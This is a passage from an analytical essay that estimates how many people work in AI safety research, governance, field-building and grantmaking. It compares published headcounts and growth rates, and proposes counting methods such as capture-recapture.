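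The same critic noted that the table lists ten non-technical FTE each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He could see a case for including all the leading companies or none, and McAleese promised to add more. If Anthropic has about as many policy staff as OpenAI, adding it would raise the total by around ten, a much smaller change than the cuts above.

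Google Scholar offers a rough check. Researchers can add subject labels to their profiles, and McAleese found more than 300 profiles with the label "AI governance". This is close to 304 mostly by luck, because anyone can choose the label, including academics who study privacy or bias and have no interest in catastrophic risk, and many think-tank researchers have no Scholar profile. Still, the Scholar count makes it less likely that the real number is only a few dozen.

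### Universities and China

The most detailed criticism of the technical table came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He said the total counted people who work at AI safety organisations, and he thought significantly more people worked on AI safety. In his experience, much safety research happens in academic groups that never use the label. He conceded that the table also counts some employees of safety organisations who work on other things, but he expected the omissions to be larger.

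McAleese agreed that he was using organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a self-described large language model researcher who splits her time between testing models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods, and whom his count would leave out. The critic answered that he also had in mind people who work on safety more or less full-time but don't describe themselves as doing so. Each of them would add a whole FTE to the count, not a fraction of one.

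The critic also checked the 2025 figure for CHAI, which McAleese had put at 10 technical FTE. Based on the centre's website and his own knowledge of who worked on what, he estimated about 18. McAleese's 2022 figure was 25. A reader who compared the two tables would conclude that the centre had lost more than half its safety researchers in three years, but the change may come largely from the 2022 estimate being too high and the 2025 estimate too low.

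The technical table has about 15 rows for university centres and professors' groups, which add up to 126 FTE. If McAleese had underestimated all of them by the same factor as CHAI, about 1.8, the correct total would be about 227, or roughly 100 more. It would be a mistake to apply that factor to every row, because one row is weak evidence about the others, and people have more reason to write in when a list undercounts their group than when its figure is about right.

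The gap may be widest in China. The same critic said the technical table omitted many Chinese groups, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety, and gave one in Beijing as an example. The table's only clearly Chinese row is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTE. The non-technical table covers China somewhat better, with 15 FTE at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association.

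*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research agendas that McAleese co-wrote, came out three months after his count. It describes Chinese AI companies as often making no attempt at safety, but academic safety research in China as growing. Neither source gives a number of people working on safety in China, so any correction for China would be a guess.

Deciding whom to add would be hard even with a full list of university groups. The CHAI researcher suggested that some American "responsible AI" initiatives, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University, might belong in the count, depending on the definition. He asked McAleese to publish his criteria. Another reader mentioned a very large social science literature on AI governance. Much of the work under these headings concerns fairness, privacy or jobs. A count that included all of it would be closer to Leech's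 estimate of useful academic work than to a count of people who set out to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Inside the AI companies

McAleese's technical rows for Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15) add up to 85 FTE. In March 2026, Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, published a figure of 373 safety staff for those three companies and xAI, more than four times as many. Her column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, explains where the number came from.

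Olson first asked the companies, which declined to give figures. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which used software to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. The firm searched broadly, looking at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The column describes all 373 people as working full-time on safety, which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of bug bounty participants in the search.

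| Company | McAleese, September 2025 (technical FTE) | Glass.ai, March 2026 (safety staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI | 45, with no row for xAI | 254 |
| Total | 85 | 373 |

Much of the difference comes from the definition of safety work. Glass.ai included people who keep AI products secure and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Both jobs make AI safer, but many of the people doing them do little work on catastrophic risk. McAleese looked for teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from their published research, which misses staff whose work isn't published. Adding his 20 non-technical FTE at OpenAI and Google DeepMind narrows the gap only slightly, to 105 against 373, and six months of hiring can't explain the rest.

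OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 materially understated how many of its people worked on reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies have an interest in a high figure, but Anthropic's point is reasonable, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may sit in a product team and have no safety title.

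The largest group of this kind works on post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour before release. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* treats part of this work as a form of alignment and puts the number of people who do it at more than 500 FTE "in some sense". The qualification is needed because post-training makes models more obedient and less harmful but also more useful and profitable, and the same person may work on both.

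McAleese's figure of 85 for these companies is probably too low as a count of people who mainly work to reduce catastrophic risk, and Glass.ai's figure of 373 is probably too high. Using Glass.ai's figure instead of McAleese's would raise the technical total from 604 to 892. Among corrections based on a published number, only including post-training teams would change the total as much.

### The estimate of "a few thousand"

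In the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) suggested that 1,100 might be too low because the count covered only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi instead estimated that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI.

The objection is partly right. McAleese's count does omit academic groups that don't use the AI safety label, and most Chinese ones. But he did include some organisations without the label, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the Leverhulme critic thought he had counted too many people at them.

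80,000 Hours didn't publish a calculation for its figure. It used the estimate to show how small the field is compared with, for example, the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Whether the number is 1,500 or 4,000 makes little difference to that point. The article also covers a wider range of risks than most counts of AI safety, including small groups using AI to seize power, AI-assisted bioweapons, conflict between great powers, and the welfare of AI systems. A specialist in one of these subjects could easily be included in 80,000 Hours' few thousand but absent from McAleese's tables.

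Todd, who had earlier settled on 300 technical researchers, gave a similar answer when a reader of his newsletter asked how many people work on each risk. From knowing the organisations in the field, he was fairly confident that the number working on misalignment (AI systems with the wrong goals) was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. His answer is more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate, and it is hardly independent support for the article because he co-founded 80,000 Hours.

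Todd also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, but had not published them, and they don't seem to have appeared since. In mid-2026, McAleese's list of posts included no update to his count. Apart from Olson's figure for four companies, no new headcount seems to have come out in 2026.

Without a new count, the best test of "a few thousand" is to add up the corrections. Each of these is generous:

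- about 100 people, if McAleese underestimated every university group as badly as CHAI
- about 245, if researchers outside the listed organisations are as common as in 2022
- 288, if Glass.ai's figure replaces his for the AI companies

Together they raise the technical total from 604 to about 1,240. Including the 500 non-technical FTE brings the whole field to about 1,740. Adding 500 people in post-training would bring it to roughly 2,240, although some of them are probably already in the Glass.ai figure.

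So adding the known omissions brings the total to even the lower end of "a few thousand" only under a broad definition. Unlisted academics and Chinese groups could make up the difference, but nobody has counted them. A total between 1,000 and 2,000 in late 2025 fits the evidence better for people whose main job is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The technical figure of 604 is more likely to be too low than too high. The non-technical figure of 500 is too high as a count of researchers.

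## How fast the research workforce grew from 2020 to 2025

McAleese's totals rose from about 400 people in September 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025. The average growth per year is

growth rate = (last count ÷ first count)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

which here gives (1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) − 1, or about 40%. The same rounded figures give 26% a year for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. Some of that growth comes from longer lists rather than more people, and the figures start only in 2022. To get back to 2020, one can look for numbers that people published at the time, or take the 2025 list and work out how large each organisation was in earlier years.

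### Counts from the time

Most of the older figures below come from a list in McAleese's 2022 post.

| Date | Estimate | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 | People working on how to make AI safe |
| 2018 | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Full-time technical alignment researchers |
| 2021 | 450 | Highly engaged members of effective altruism who worked on AI safety |
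| 2022 | About 200 | People working directly on technical safety |
| September 2022 | About 300 | Technical FTE |
| September 2025 | About 600 | Technical FTE |

McAleese dates the figure of 50 to 2020 and credits it to the news site Vox, but the Vox article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, is from 2018. A copy from December 2018 already contains the sentence about 50 people, and CHAI (2018) reported on 21 December 2018 that the article quoted two of its staff. McAleese may have taken the date from a later version of the page. Vox wrote only that "it has been estimated", so the number came from someone else and could be older still.

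The growth rate depends heavily on the date of the starting count. Growth from 50 people in 2020 to 604 in 2025 would be 65% a year. If the count of 50 dates from December 2018, the same increase took almost seven years, or about 45% a year.

The 2021 figure is harder to check because McAleese credits it to a presentation and gives no author or method. "Fewer than 100" is also only an upper limit. 80,000 Hours had already used the phrase in 2017, as Leech noted in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, and the field could have tripled between 2017 and 2021 without making either statement false. The 450 members of effective altruism are a much wider group, which probably includes people in governance and field-building.

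Estimates from 2022 alone differ by a factor of three. Todd wrote on Twitter that there were about 100 researchers, and two forum posts gave 150 and 100 to 200. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours first estimated 300 people and classed about two thirds of them as technical. Hilton later raised the technical figure from about 200 to about 300 within roughly a year, but mainly because he added new sources.

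Comparing two figures from the same person avoids some of this trouble. Todd estimated that the number of researchers grew from about 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2022, or 27% a year. He later said the 2022 figure was off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth, so the true rate was probably higher.

Leech's work is the most useful for 2020. He counted 37 full-time Alignment Forum authors among 94 people who had posted there since late 2018. He later recalled that his headcount from that time was 300, with about half of them working on strategy and policy. Others who knew the organisations thought this was far too high. For instance, he had counted 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when its website listed nine research staff. Leech replied that insiders had told him the institute had many more people than were listed on its staff page.

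There were therefore probably between 50 and 150 technical researchers in 2020. If there were 100, the number grew by about 43% a year from 2020 to 2025.

### Rebuilding past years from a later list

McAleese calculated his own growth rates with the other method. He took each organisation's founding year and current size, assumed its size in the years between, added up the sizes for each past year, and fitted a curve to the totals.

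McAleese made different assumptions in his two posts about how each organisation grew. In 2022 he assumed that each one grew in a straight line from zero. He gave DeepMind 20 safety researchers and a founding year of 2012, so the model has 0 in 2012, 10 in 2017 and 20 in 2022. In 2025 he assumed that every organisation had its present size from the day it began, so the newer model has 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year since 2010. He confirmed this when a reader asked why his historical numbers had risen so much.

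Estimated growth was 28% a year since 2000 in the 2022 model and 21% a year since 2010 in the 2025 model. Part of the difference comes from the new assumption, which raises the estimates for the early years and so lowers the growth rate.

The two assumptions strongly affect the curve when applied to the corrected 2025 technical table. Three groups closed in 2024, so both columns exclude them from that year onward.

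| Year | Constant size | Straight-line growth from zero | Count from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | 44 | About 50 |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | |
| 2021 | 264 | 87 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 | 277 |
| 2023 | 522 | 218 | |
| 2024 | 580 | 347 | |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |
| Average growth, 2020–2025 | 31% a year | 54% a year | |

If we assume each organisation's size stayed constant, growth seems to slow sharply, from 71% in 2021 to 4% in 2025. If we assume each organisation grew in a straight line, growth seems to speed up, from 24% to 74%. Both columns use the same organisations and the same 2025 sizes, so neither is good evidence that the field's growth was slowing or accelerating.

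The constant-size figures are too high for the early years. The model includes 40 people at Anthropic from 2021, but McAleese himself had estimated only 15 there in 2022. Another reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

Straight-line growth comes closer to the counts from 2018 and 2021, but it is too low for 2022, when McAleese found 197 people at named organisations alone. New groups often hire most of their staff quickly. McAleese counted 69 researchers in 2022 at groups founded that year or the year before, while the straight-line model gives about 27.

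Both versions also omit groups that closed and have no row in the data. Encultured AI, for example, had two researchers in the 2022 table but doesn't appear in the 2025 one. These omissions make past headcounts too low and growth rates too high, but the constant-size assumption has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

Assuming constant sizes, the technical field grew by 12% a year from 2010 to 2020, from 50 FTE to 154, and then by 31% a year from 2020 to 2025. Neither of McAleese's published rates describes the later period. The 21% is an average over all fifteen years, including the slow first ten. Safety may be falling behind work on making AI more capable, as one reader concluded after comparing the 21% with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year in that work. But the comparison doesn't show this, because the 30–40% covers only recent years.

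### More people or a longer list

Another reader noticed that McAleese's 2022 model had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 model had more than 100 for the same year. Some of the difference comes from the new assumption, and some from additional organisations McAleese had found. The reader suggested that if each new count finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current count is probably missing a similar share, and the true total is perhaps 50–100% higher.

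Matching the 2022 and 2025 tables row by row shows where the growth came from.

| Organisations in the 2025 tables | Technical FTE | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Also on the 2022 list | 223 (197 in 2022) | 166 (76 in 2022) |
| Founded by 2021 but not on the 2022 list | 96 | 107 |
| Founded in 2022 or later and not on the 2022 list | 285 | 216 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

The technical groups on the 2022 list barely grew overall. Anthropic and Apart Research together added 51 people, while the rest shrank from 178 to 153. Three groups closed, but some of the decline, such as CHAI's, is probably an error in the estimates. Nearly half of the people counted in 2025 work at newer groups that were not on the 2022 list. The largest of these are the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire.

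The 2022 list omits 96 FTE at older groups, which makes growth look faster than it was, but the "Other" row of 80 people was dropped after 2022, which makes it look slower. The two groups partly overlap because both include people at MATS. Without "Other", the 2022 total is between 197 and 293, depending on how many of the 96 FTE are added. Growth to 604 in 2025 is then between 27% and 45% a year, compared with 30% in the unadjusted tables.

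#### Governance

The longer list of organisations accounts for more of the growth in the non-technical total, which rose from 86 to 489 FTE in the tables, or 78% a year. Only 90 of the 403 additional FTE are at the twelve organisations on both lists. Those twelve grew by 30% a year, led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which went from 10 to 40 FTE.

Even some of the 90 are doubtful. McAleese raised his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre from 4 FTE to 25. His 2022 estimate was originally 10, but he cut it after a reader objected that few of the centre's researchers worked on AI safety. Applying the cut to a quarter suggested by a researcher at the centre reduces the 2025 figure to about 6 and the twelve organisations' growth rate to 25% a year.

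Another 107 FTE are at ten organisations that existed by 2021 but weren't on the 2022 list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and The Future Society. They presumably had staff in 2022, about 49 people if they grew at the same rate as the twelve. Including them would raise the 2022 total from 86 to 135, and growth to 489 would be 54% a year instead of 78%.

The 216 FTE at newer organisations are mostly real growth, but about two thirds of them work for government bodies, advocacy groups and watchdogs. The largest of these organisations, the European AI Office, opened only in 2024. If we exclude these kinds of organisation and Open Philanthropy from both years, and allow for institutes that McAleese missed in 2022, the number of governance researchers grew from about 120 to 304. That is 37% a year, much closer to the technical rate than the published totals imply.

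Google Scholar profiles suggest faster growth. The number with the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to 300 or more in 2025, an increase of at least 88% a year. But some academics who already studied technology policy probably added the label when the subject became popular.

### Fitted curves

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese found that an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage each year, fitted the technical data best, and that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. McAleese gives the linear model an annual growth rate of about 30%, but a straight line rises by the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets larger.

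This is probably the average growth rate between the two ends of the line. If each organization's size is held constant, the non-technical table grows from 10 FTE in 2010 to 489 in 2025, or 30% a year. But those 10 are DeepMind's present policy staff, whom the model counts from the company's founding in 2010. If DeepMind had only one such employee that year, the rate would be 51%. The straight line also doesn't show a change of pace that McAleese noticed around 2023. The same series gains about 24 FTE a year up to 2022 and 65 a year after that.

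One reader thought the technical curves looked more like S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off, because they flattened in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September and that his data lacked organisations that would start later in the year. The missing months explain only a little of the flattening. Groups founded in 2025 had added 24 FTE by September, and three more months at that pace would add about eight. Growth had also slowed in 2024, a complete year, when new groups added 83 FTE and closures removed 25.

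The constant-size assumption explains more of the flat end of the curve. It lets the total rise only when someone founds a new organisation, because the model spreads recent hiring at existing ones over their whole history. If METR doubled its staff in 2025, the curve would also go up in 2023 and 2024, and the increase from 2024 to 2025 would stay the same. New groups are also small at first and harder to find through a web search. We therefore can't tell from the flat end of the curve whether hiring slowed.

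#### The 2022 forecast

McAleese's old model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, but his new count was 604, so the forecast was 20% too low. Most of the error came from a low starting figure, because he had built the model on an earlier version of his table. Working backwards from 484 at the model's growth rate of 28% a year gives about 231 people in 2022, well below his final estimate of 277. Starting from 277, the same rate would have given 581 in 2025.

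That near match is partly luck, since the two numbers don't cover the same people. The old model included 50 researchers from the Alignment Forum, and the 2025 count has no separate entry for them. The forecast was 43% below the rough total of 850, which allows for people outside the listed organisations.

McAleese's 2022 post gives two dates by which he expected the technical field to reach 1,000 researchers, 2028 and 2030. If the field kept growing at 28% a year from 604 researchers, it would reach 1,000 in late 2027.

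## Counting paid field-building staff

As of spring 2026, no reliable headcount covered every role in AI safety, including operations staff, managers and the people who run training programmes, and none seems to have appeared since. The nearest published figure for field-builders is almost four years old and measures something else. A rough count from the staff pages of six well-known organisations gives about 170 people. There are perhaps another 30 to 60 grantmakers.

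### Hilton's 770 complementary workers

In January 2023 Hilton estimated that 770 FTE worked in roles complementary to direct work on AI risk, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. That interval is too wide to be much use as a headcount, but the reasons for its width matter because anyone who scales up from a few organisations to the whole field will have similar problems.

Hilton applied the average ratio of staff to researchers in AI Watch to his total of about 419 direct workers. This gives about 1.8 complementary workers for each direct worker. He assumed that the ratio followed a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. If its 90% interval is centred on 1.8 and starts near zero, it must end at about 3.7. For exactly 419 direct workers, that would mean between 0 and about 1,540 complementary workers. Hilton's interval is wider because he was also unsure about the 419.

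Unless Hilton cut this bell curve off at zero, almost 5% of it is negative, which is impossible because the field can't have fewer staff than researchers. A lognormal curve, which he used for the number of staff, can't fall below zero and would also have suited the ratio of complementary to direct workers.

The width of the ratio's interval suggests that Hilton also calculated it from the standard deviation, which measures how much individual organisations differ from one another. The average ratio across many organisations is less uncertain than the ratio at any one of them, and its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of organisations. Hilton didn't say how many organisations he used, but with 16, for example, the interval would shrink to about 1.4–2.3, giving 580 to 960 complementary workers for 419 direct ones. The true uncertainty would be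 larger, because the organisations with good data may not be typical.

Averaging organisations' ratios of staff to researchers also gives a tiny organisation as much weight as a large one. Suppose an institute has 20 researchers and 10 other staff, and a fellowship has one researcher and nine other staff. The institute has 1.5 total staff per researcher and the fellowship has 10, so the average is 5.75. But together they have 40 staff and 21 researchers, or about 1.9 staff per researcher. Dividing total staff by total researchers avoids this error, while averaging the number of researchers per staff member only reduces it.

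Even with a better interval, the 770 would mostly be support staff at research institutes, who don't recruit or train people for the field. AI Watch also left out funders, so the staff numbers behind the ratio include few or no grantmakers. The method ties the number of complementary workers to the number of researchers, so its estimate of field-building would rise whenever a research institute hired more scientists.

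### Building a list and reading staff pages

Counting field-builders requires a list of organisations, and grants are a good place to start because most of these organisations depend on them. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, listed the team's biggest grantees as MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Constellation, BlueDot Impact, LISA, the journalism fellowship Tarbell, 80,000 Hours and FAR.AI's events. The 80,000 Hours career guide also lists Kairos, the policy fellowships at Horizon and IAPS, and several others.

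Job boards can reveal organisations that are new or have other funders. The 80,000 Hours board is the obvious one to use, and 80,000 Hours staff contacted 91 employers for one recent survey. But the board has no filter for field-building, so someone has to check the vacancies by hand. Staff biographies are also useful, because field-builders often move between programmes. Biographies at MATS and Constellation mention earlier jobs or training at Pivotal, ERA, AI Safety Camp and ML4Good, none of which is among the grantees that Bergal named.

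The next step is to count the people on each staff page, leaving out boards, outside advisers and trainees. Boards in particular would cause double counting. One member of the MATS board also chairs BlueDot Impact's board and sits on LISA's, so he could be counted three times even though none of these is a staff position.

At an organisation that exists to train or support others, the operations staff count too. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), however, is a research institute that also runs fellowships. Its *Team* page lists a director of talent among mostly researchers, and only that director and any others who run the fellowships should count as field-builders.

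Some organisations do several kinds of work with the same support staff. A reasonable way to divide them is to count the people who do field-building and then add the same share of the support staff:

field-builders = F + S × F ÷ (F + O)

Here F is the number of staff who do field-building, O is the number who do other work, and S is the number who support both.

80,000 Hours is a good example because it publishes the size of each team. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), it reached 50 staff in early 2026:

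| Team | Staff |
|---|---|
| Career services | 12 |
| Web | 6 |
| Marketing and growth | 3 |
| Podcast | 7 |
| Video | 4 |
| Operations and chief executive's office | 18 |

If the podcast and video teams count as communicators rather than field-builders, then F is 21, O is 11 and S is 18. The formula gives 21 + 18 × 21/32, or about 33 field-builders. Counting only career services as field-building would give 19, and counting everyone would give 50. A stricter count would also subtract the time staff spend on problems other than AI, but there seems to be no published figure for that.

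Each number needs a date, because these teams change quickly. Constellation had 11 full-time staff according to an advertisement that was still online in August 2025. By December 2026, its staff page listed 33 people. Comparing the older figure with a later one for MATS would badly distort the relative sizes of the two organizations.

### Team sizes in 2026

Most figures in the table come from staff pages and announcements from the second half of 2026, but the LISA figure comes from an older job advertisement.

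| Organisation | Main work | Date | Staff | Field-builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Research fellowship | November 2026 | 71 | 71 |
| 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* | Career advice, podcast and video | November 2026 | 61 | 40 |
| Constellation | Shared offices, fellowships and events | December 2026 | 33 | 33 |
| Kairos (2026) | University group support, remote research programme and workshops | September 2026 | 12 | 12 |
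| BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* | Courses | June 2026 | 7 | 7 |
| LISA | Shared offices | Before September 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | | 189 | 168 |

The 40 for 80,000 Hours assumes that about two thirds of its staff still did field-building in November, as in the earlier breakdown.

MATS accounts for more than 40% of the field-builders in the table. Its staff page lists 28 research managers and three more people who seem to do the same job. Constellation has another seven research programme managers. Classifying these 38 people as researchers would reduce the total number of field-builders to 130.

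At Constellation, the difficulty is deciding whether to count operations staff. About 17 of the 33 staff lead the organisation or run its events, fellowships and support for founders. The other 16 work in finance, human resources, data, IT, facilities and catering, and include an executive chef. The chef probably doesn't belong in a count of people who make decisions about the field, but does belong in a count of the staff it takes to run a shared research centre.

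Staff pages can be incomplete. Built In's job page *Constellation Institute* advertises a job running IT, security, facilities and catering with a staff of about 11 to 15. Constellation's own staff page shows only four people in site operations. The rest may be contractors, or unlisted kitchen and cleaning staff.

The table also counts heads rather than FTEs. At MATS, five staff members were still studying for degrees and one was also a professor at Lancaster University. Some may work part-time for MATS, but the biographies don't give their hours. One research manager also helps organise AI Safety Poland, so a separate count of local organisers could easily include him again.

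Two of the smaller teams were growing fast when they published their figures. Kairos had three people in January 2026. It then raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and aimed to grow from 12 staff to 18 by the end of the year. BlueDot Impact had raised $25 million and planned to grow from seven people to 20. If both reached their targets, the table undercounts their staff by 19.

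Several organisations that belong in a full count are missing from the table:

- **FAR.AI** does research and also runs alignment workshops. Its staff page, *Team*, includes a head of programs, but the size of the events team is unclear.
- **Apart Research** must have some staff who run its programmes for newcomers, but McAleese counted all 30 of its FTE as technical researchers.
- **GovAI and IAPS** both do research and run fellowships. GovAI has its director of talent, and IAPS has tried to hire someone to help run its fellowship, so each probably has at least one or two field-builders.
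- **Horizon and Tarbell** place people in policy and journalism. Nearly all their staff would probably count as field-builders.
- **CEA** works on effective altruism in general, so only part of its staff would count.

Under these definitions, 168 is therefore a minimum for the six organisations in the table, and it provides little evidence about the size of other organisations.

### Grantmakers

Grantmakers mostly work for separate organisations, so they need their own count. In early 2026 Bergal wrote that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had 11 staff and made up a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. This implies that about 33 people there worked on AI grants. The team also funded work on other catastrophic risks, but by then it focused mostly on AI.

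The only published worldwide estimate of AI safety grantmaking staff is in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell, who had spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, thought 30 to 60 FTE investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

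Hazell was counting the FTEs spent on grants. The lower end of his estimate looks too low for a headcount, since Coefficient Giving alone had about 33 people and he lists at least five other funders, including Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Astralis Foundation. He estimated that he had spent a third of his own time on other work. If that was typical, Coefficient Giving's 33 people did about 22 FTEs of grantmaking.

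Much of the remaining third went on advising grantees, introducing people to each other and helping organisations find staff. This is also field-building, so it makes more sense to count a full-time grantmaker as one field-builder than as two thirds of one. Counted this way, grantmakers probably number in the upper half of Hazell's range or slightly above it.

The amount of money gives a rough check on Bergal's figure. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from its main funder, and thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If every grantmaker directed at least that much, directing $1 billion would take no more than 33 people, which matches. The check is rough because some senior staff manage others and some grants are much quicker to make than others.

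Hazell also compared old versions of Coefficient Giving's staff list and found that the number of programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. That is 26–36% a year, about the same as the growth in technical researchers over nearly the same period. The count includes programme staff who don't work on AI. Still, archived staff pages are a promising way to measure the growth of field-building, because they show who worked somewhere at the time and don't require assumptions about the years in between.

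The number of grantmakers may rise faster from now on. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, argues that the field will need dozens more even if annual giving only doubles. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and wants to hire, so their claims of a shortage are not independent. But Coefficient Giving extended an application deadline in May because too few people had applied, and said that it often hires fewer people than planned. The number of grantmakers therefore won't necessarily double within a year, even if the budget does.

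Temporary grantmakers are easy to miss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in people who know the field to assess applications for a month or two. Each works 0.08 to 0.17 FTE over a year, close to the OECD's threshold for leaving someone out. They pose the same problem as the volunteers and part-timers who run local groups and courses.

Adding the 11 people on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team to the 168 programme staff gives 179 paid field-builders, a minimum for the organisations checked. Replacing the 11 with Hazell's worldwide range gives about 200 to 230, but Hazell's range is a quick guess rather than a count.

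### Estimating what the lists miss

The rest can't be reliably estimated from the number of trainees, which programmes publish more often than the size of their staff, because the ratio of trainees to staff varies too much. MATS has around 100 fellows in a cohort and 71 staff, or about 1.4 fellows per staff member. Kairos had 12 staff when it expected to accept well over 500 people in one round of SPAR, its remote research programme. That is more than 40 participants per staff member, even though the same team was also running workshops and supporting university groups. The estimate would change by a factor of about thirty depending on which programme was treated as typical.

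A better method is capture–recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of organisations:

N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m

N is the total number of organisations, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of organisations on both.

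Suppose, for example, that 40 field-building organisations appear on a funder's grants list, 30 on a job board, and 20 on both. Two thirds of the job board's organisations are also on the funder's list, so that list probably contains about two thirds of all organisations. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30/20 = 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 organisations, so about ten are missing from both.

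This works only if being on one list makes an organisation neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, large, well-known organisations are more likely to be on both. This makes the overlap, m, too big, and because the formula divides by m, the estimate is too low.

A second invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 organisations, 50 well known and 50 obscure. Each list includes 80% of the well-known ones and 20% of the obscure ones, so each has 40 + 10 = 50 names. The expected overlap is 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 well-known organisations and 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 obscure ones, or 34 in all. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50/34, or about 74. The two lists together contain 66 organisations, so the estimate implies that about eight are missing, when 34 actually are.

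Real lists show the same problem. Leaving out funders, university groups and purely public communication, Bergal named nine organisations or events that her team had funded. The 80,000 Hours guide to field-building names 13, including eight of Bergal's nine. The formula estimates a total of 9 × 13/8, or about 14.6. The two lists together have 14 names, so the estimate implies that hardly any are missing.

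That is wrong, because neither list includes Apart Research, Pivotal, ERA, AI Safety Camp or ML4Good, all of which run programmes for people entering the field. Both lists were meant to give prominent examples. They also aren't independent, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and Bergal commented on a draft of the guide.

Comparing lists made in quite different ways would be better, such as one funder's complete grants database and the previous employers named in staff biographies. The lists would still be somewhat dependent, since well-known programmes get more grants and have more former employees. Lists that cover separate parts of the field cause the opposite error. A directory of European groups and a job board for American employers would overlap little, so the estimate would be much too high.

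Mismatched names have the same effect. SPAR, the Pathfinder Fellowship and the Global Challenges Project are all part of Kairos. If one list has SPAR and the other has Kairos, a careless counter will miss the overlap and count two organisations. The lists should also date from about the same time, because Kairos took over SPAR and the Global Challenges Project after other people had started them.

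Estimating the number of people from the number of organisations also requires an estimate of team size. An organisation missing from both a funder's database and a job board is more likely to resemble LISA, which has five staff, than MATS. Ten missing organisations of LISA's size would add 50 people, while ten of the average size in the staff table, which is 28 field-builders across six organisations, would add 280. Someone could narrow this range by looking up the team sizes of a random sample of organisations that are on only one list, since those missing from both are probably at least as small.

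## Counting part-time organisers and course facilitators

BlueDot Impact had 20 paid staff in November 2026, up from the seven in the staff table above. Its *About us* page lists course leads, grants staff and operations staff, but nobody whose job is to lead the weekly discussion groups. In May, a recruiter said BlueDot had more than 40 active facilitators. Someone counting from staff pages would therefore miss about two thirds of the people who run BlueDot's courses.

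University groups are even harder to count because most have no payroll. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gives student organisers a mentor and covers their groups' expenses, but only selected graduate students could get a stipend, according to Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* from July 2025. Organisers usually serve for a term or a year and then hand over. Facilitators can come and go even faster. In July 2026, BlueDot Impact was running most of its courses in both five-week and five-day versions. A headcount on a fixed date would include a facilitator of a five-day course only if the course was running then.

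### University and city groups

Kairos has the best records of university groups. Open Philanthropy handed it the funding for most of these groups in 2025, so its list of grantees is the natural place to start a count.

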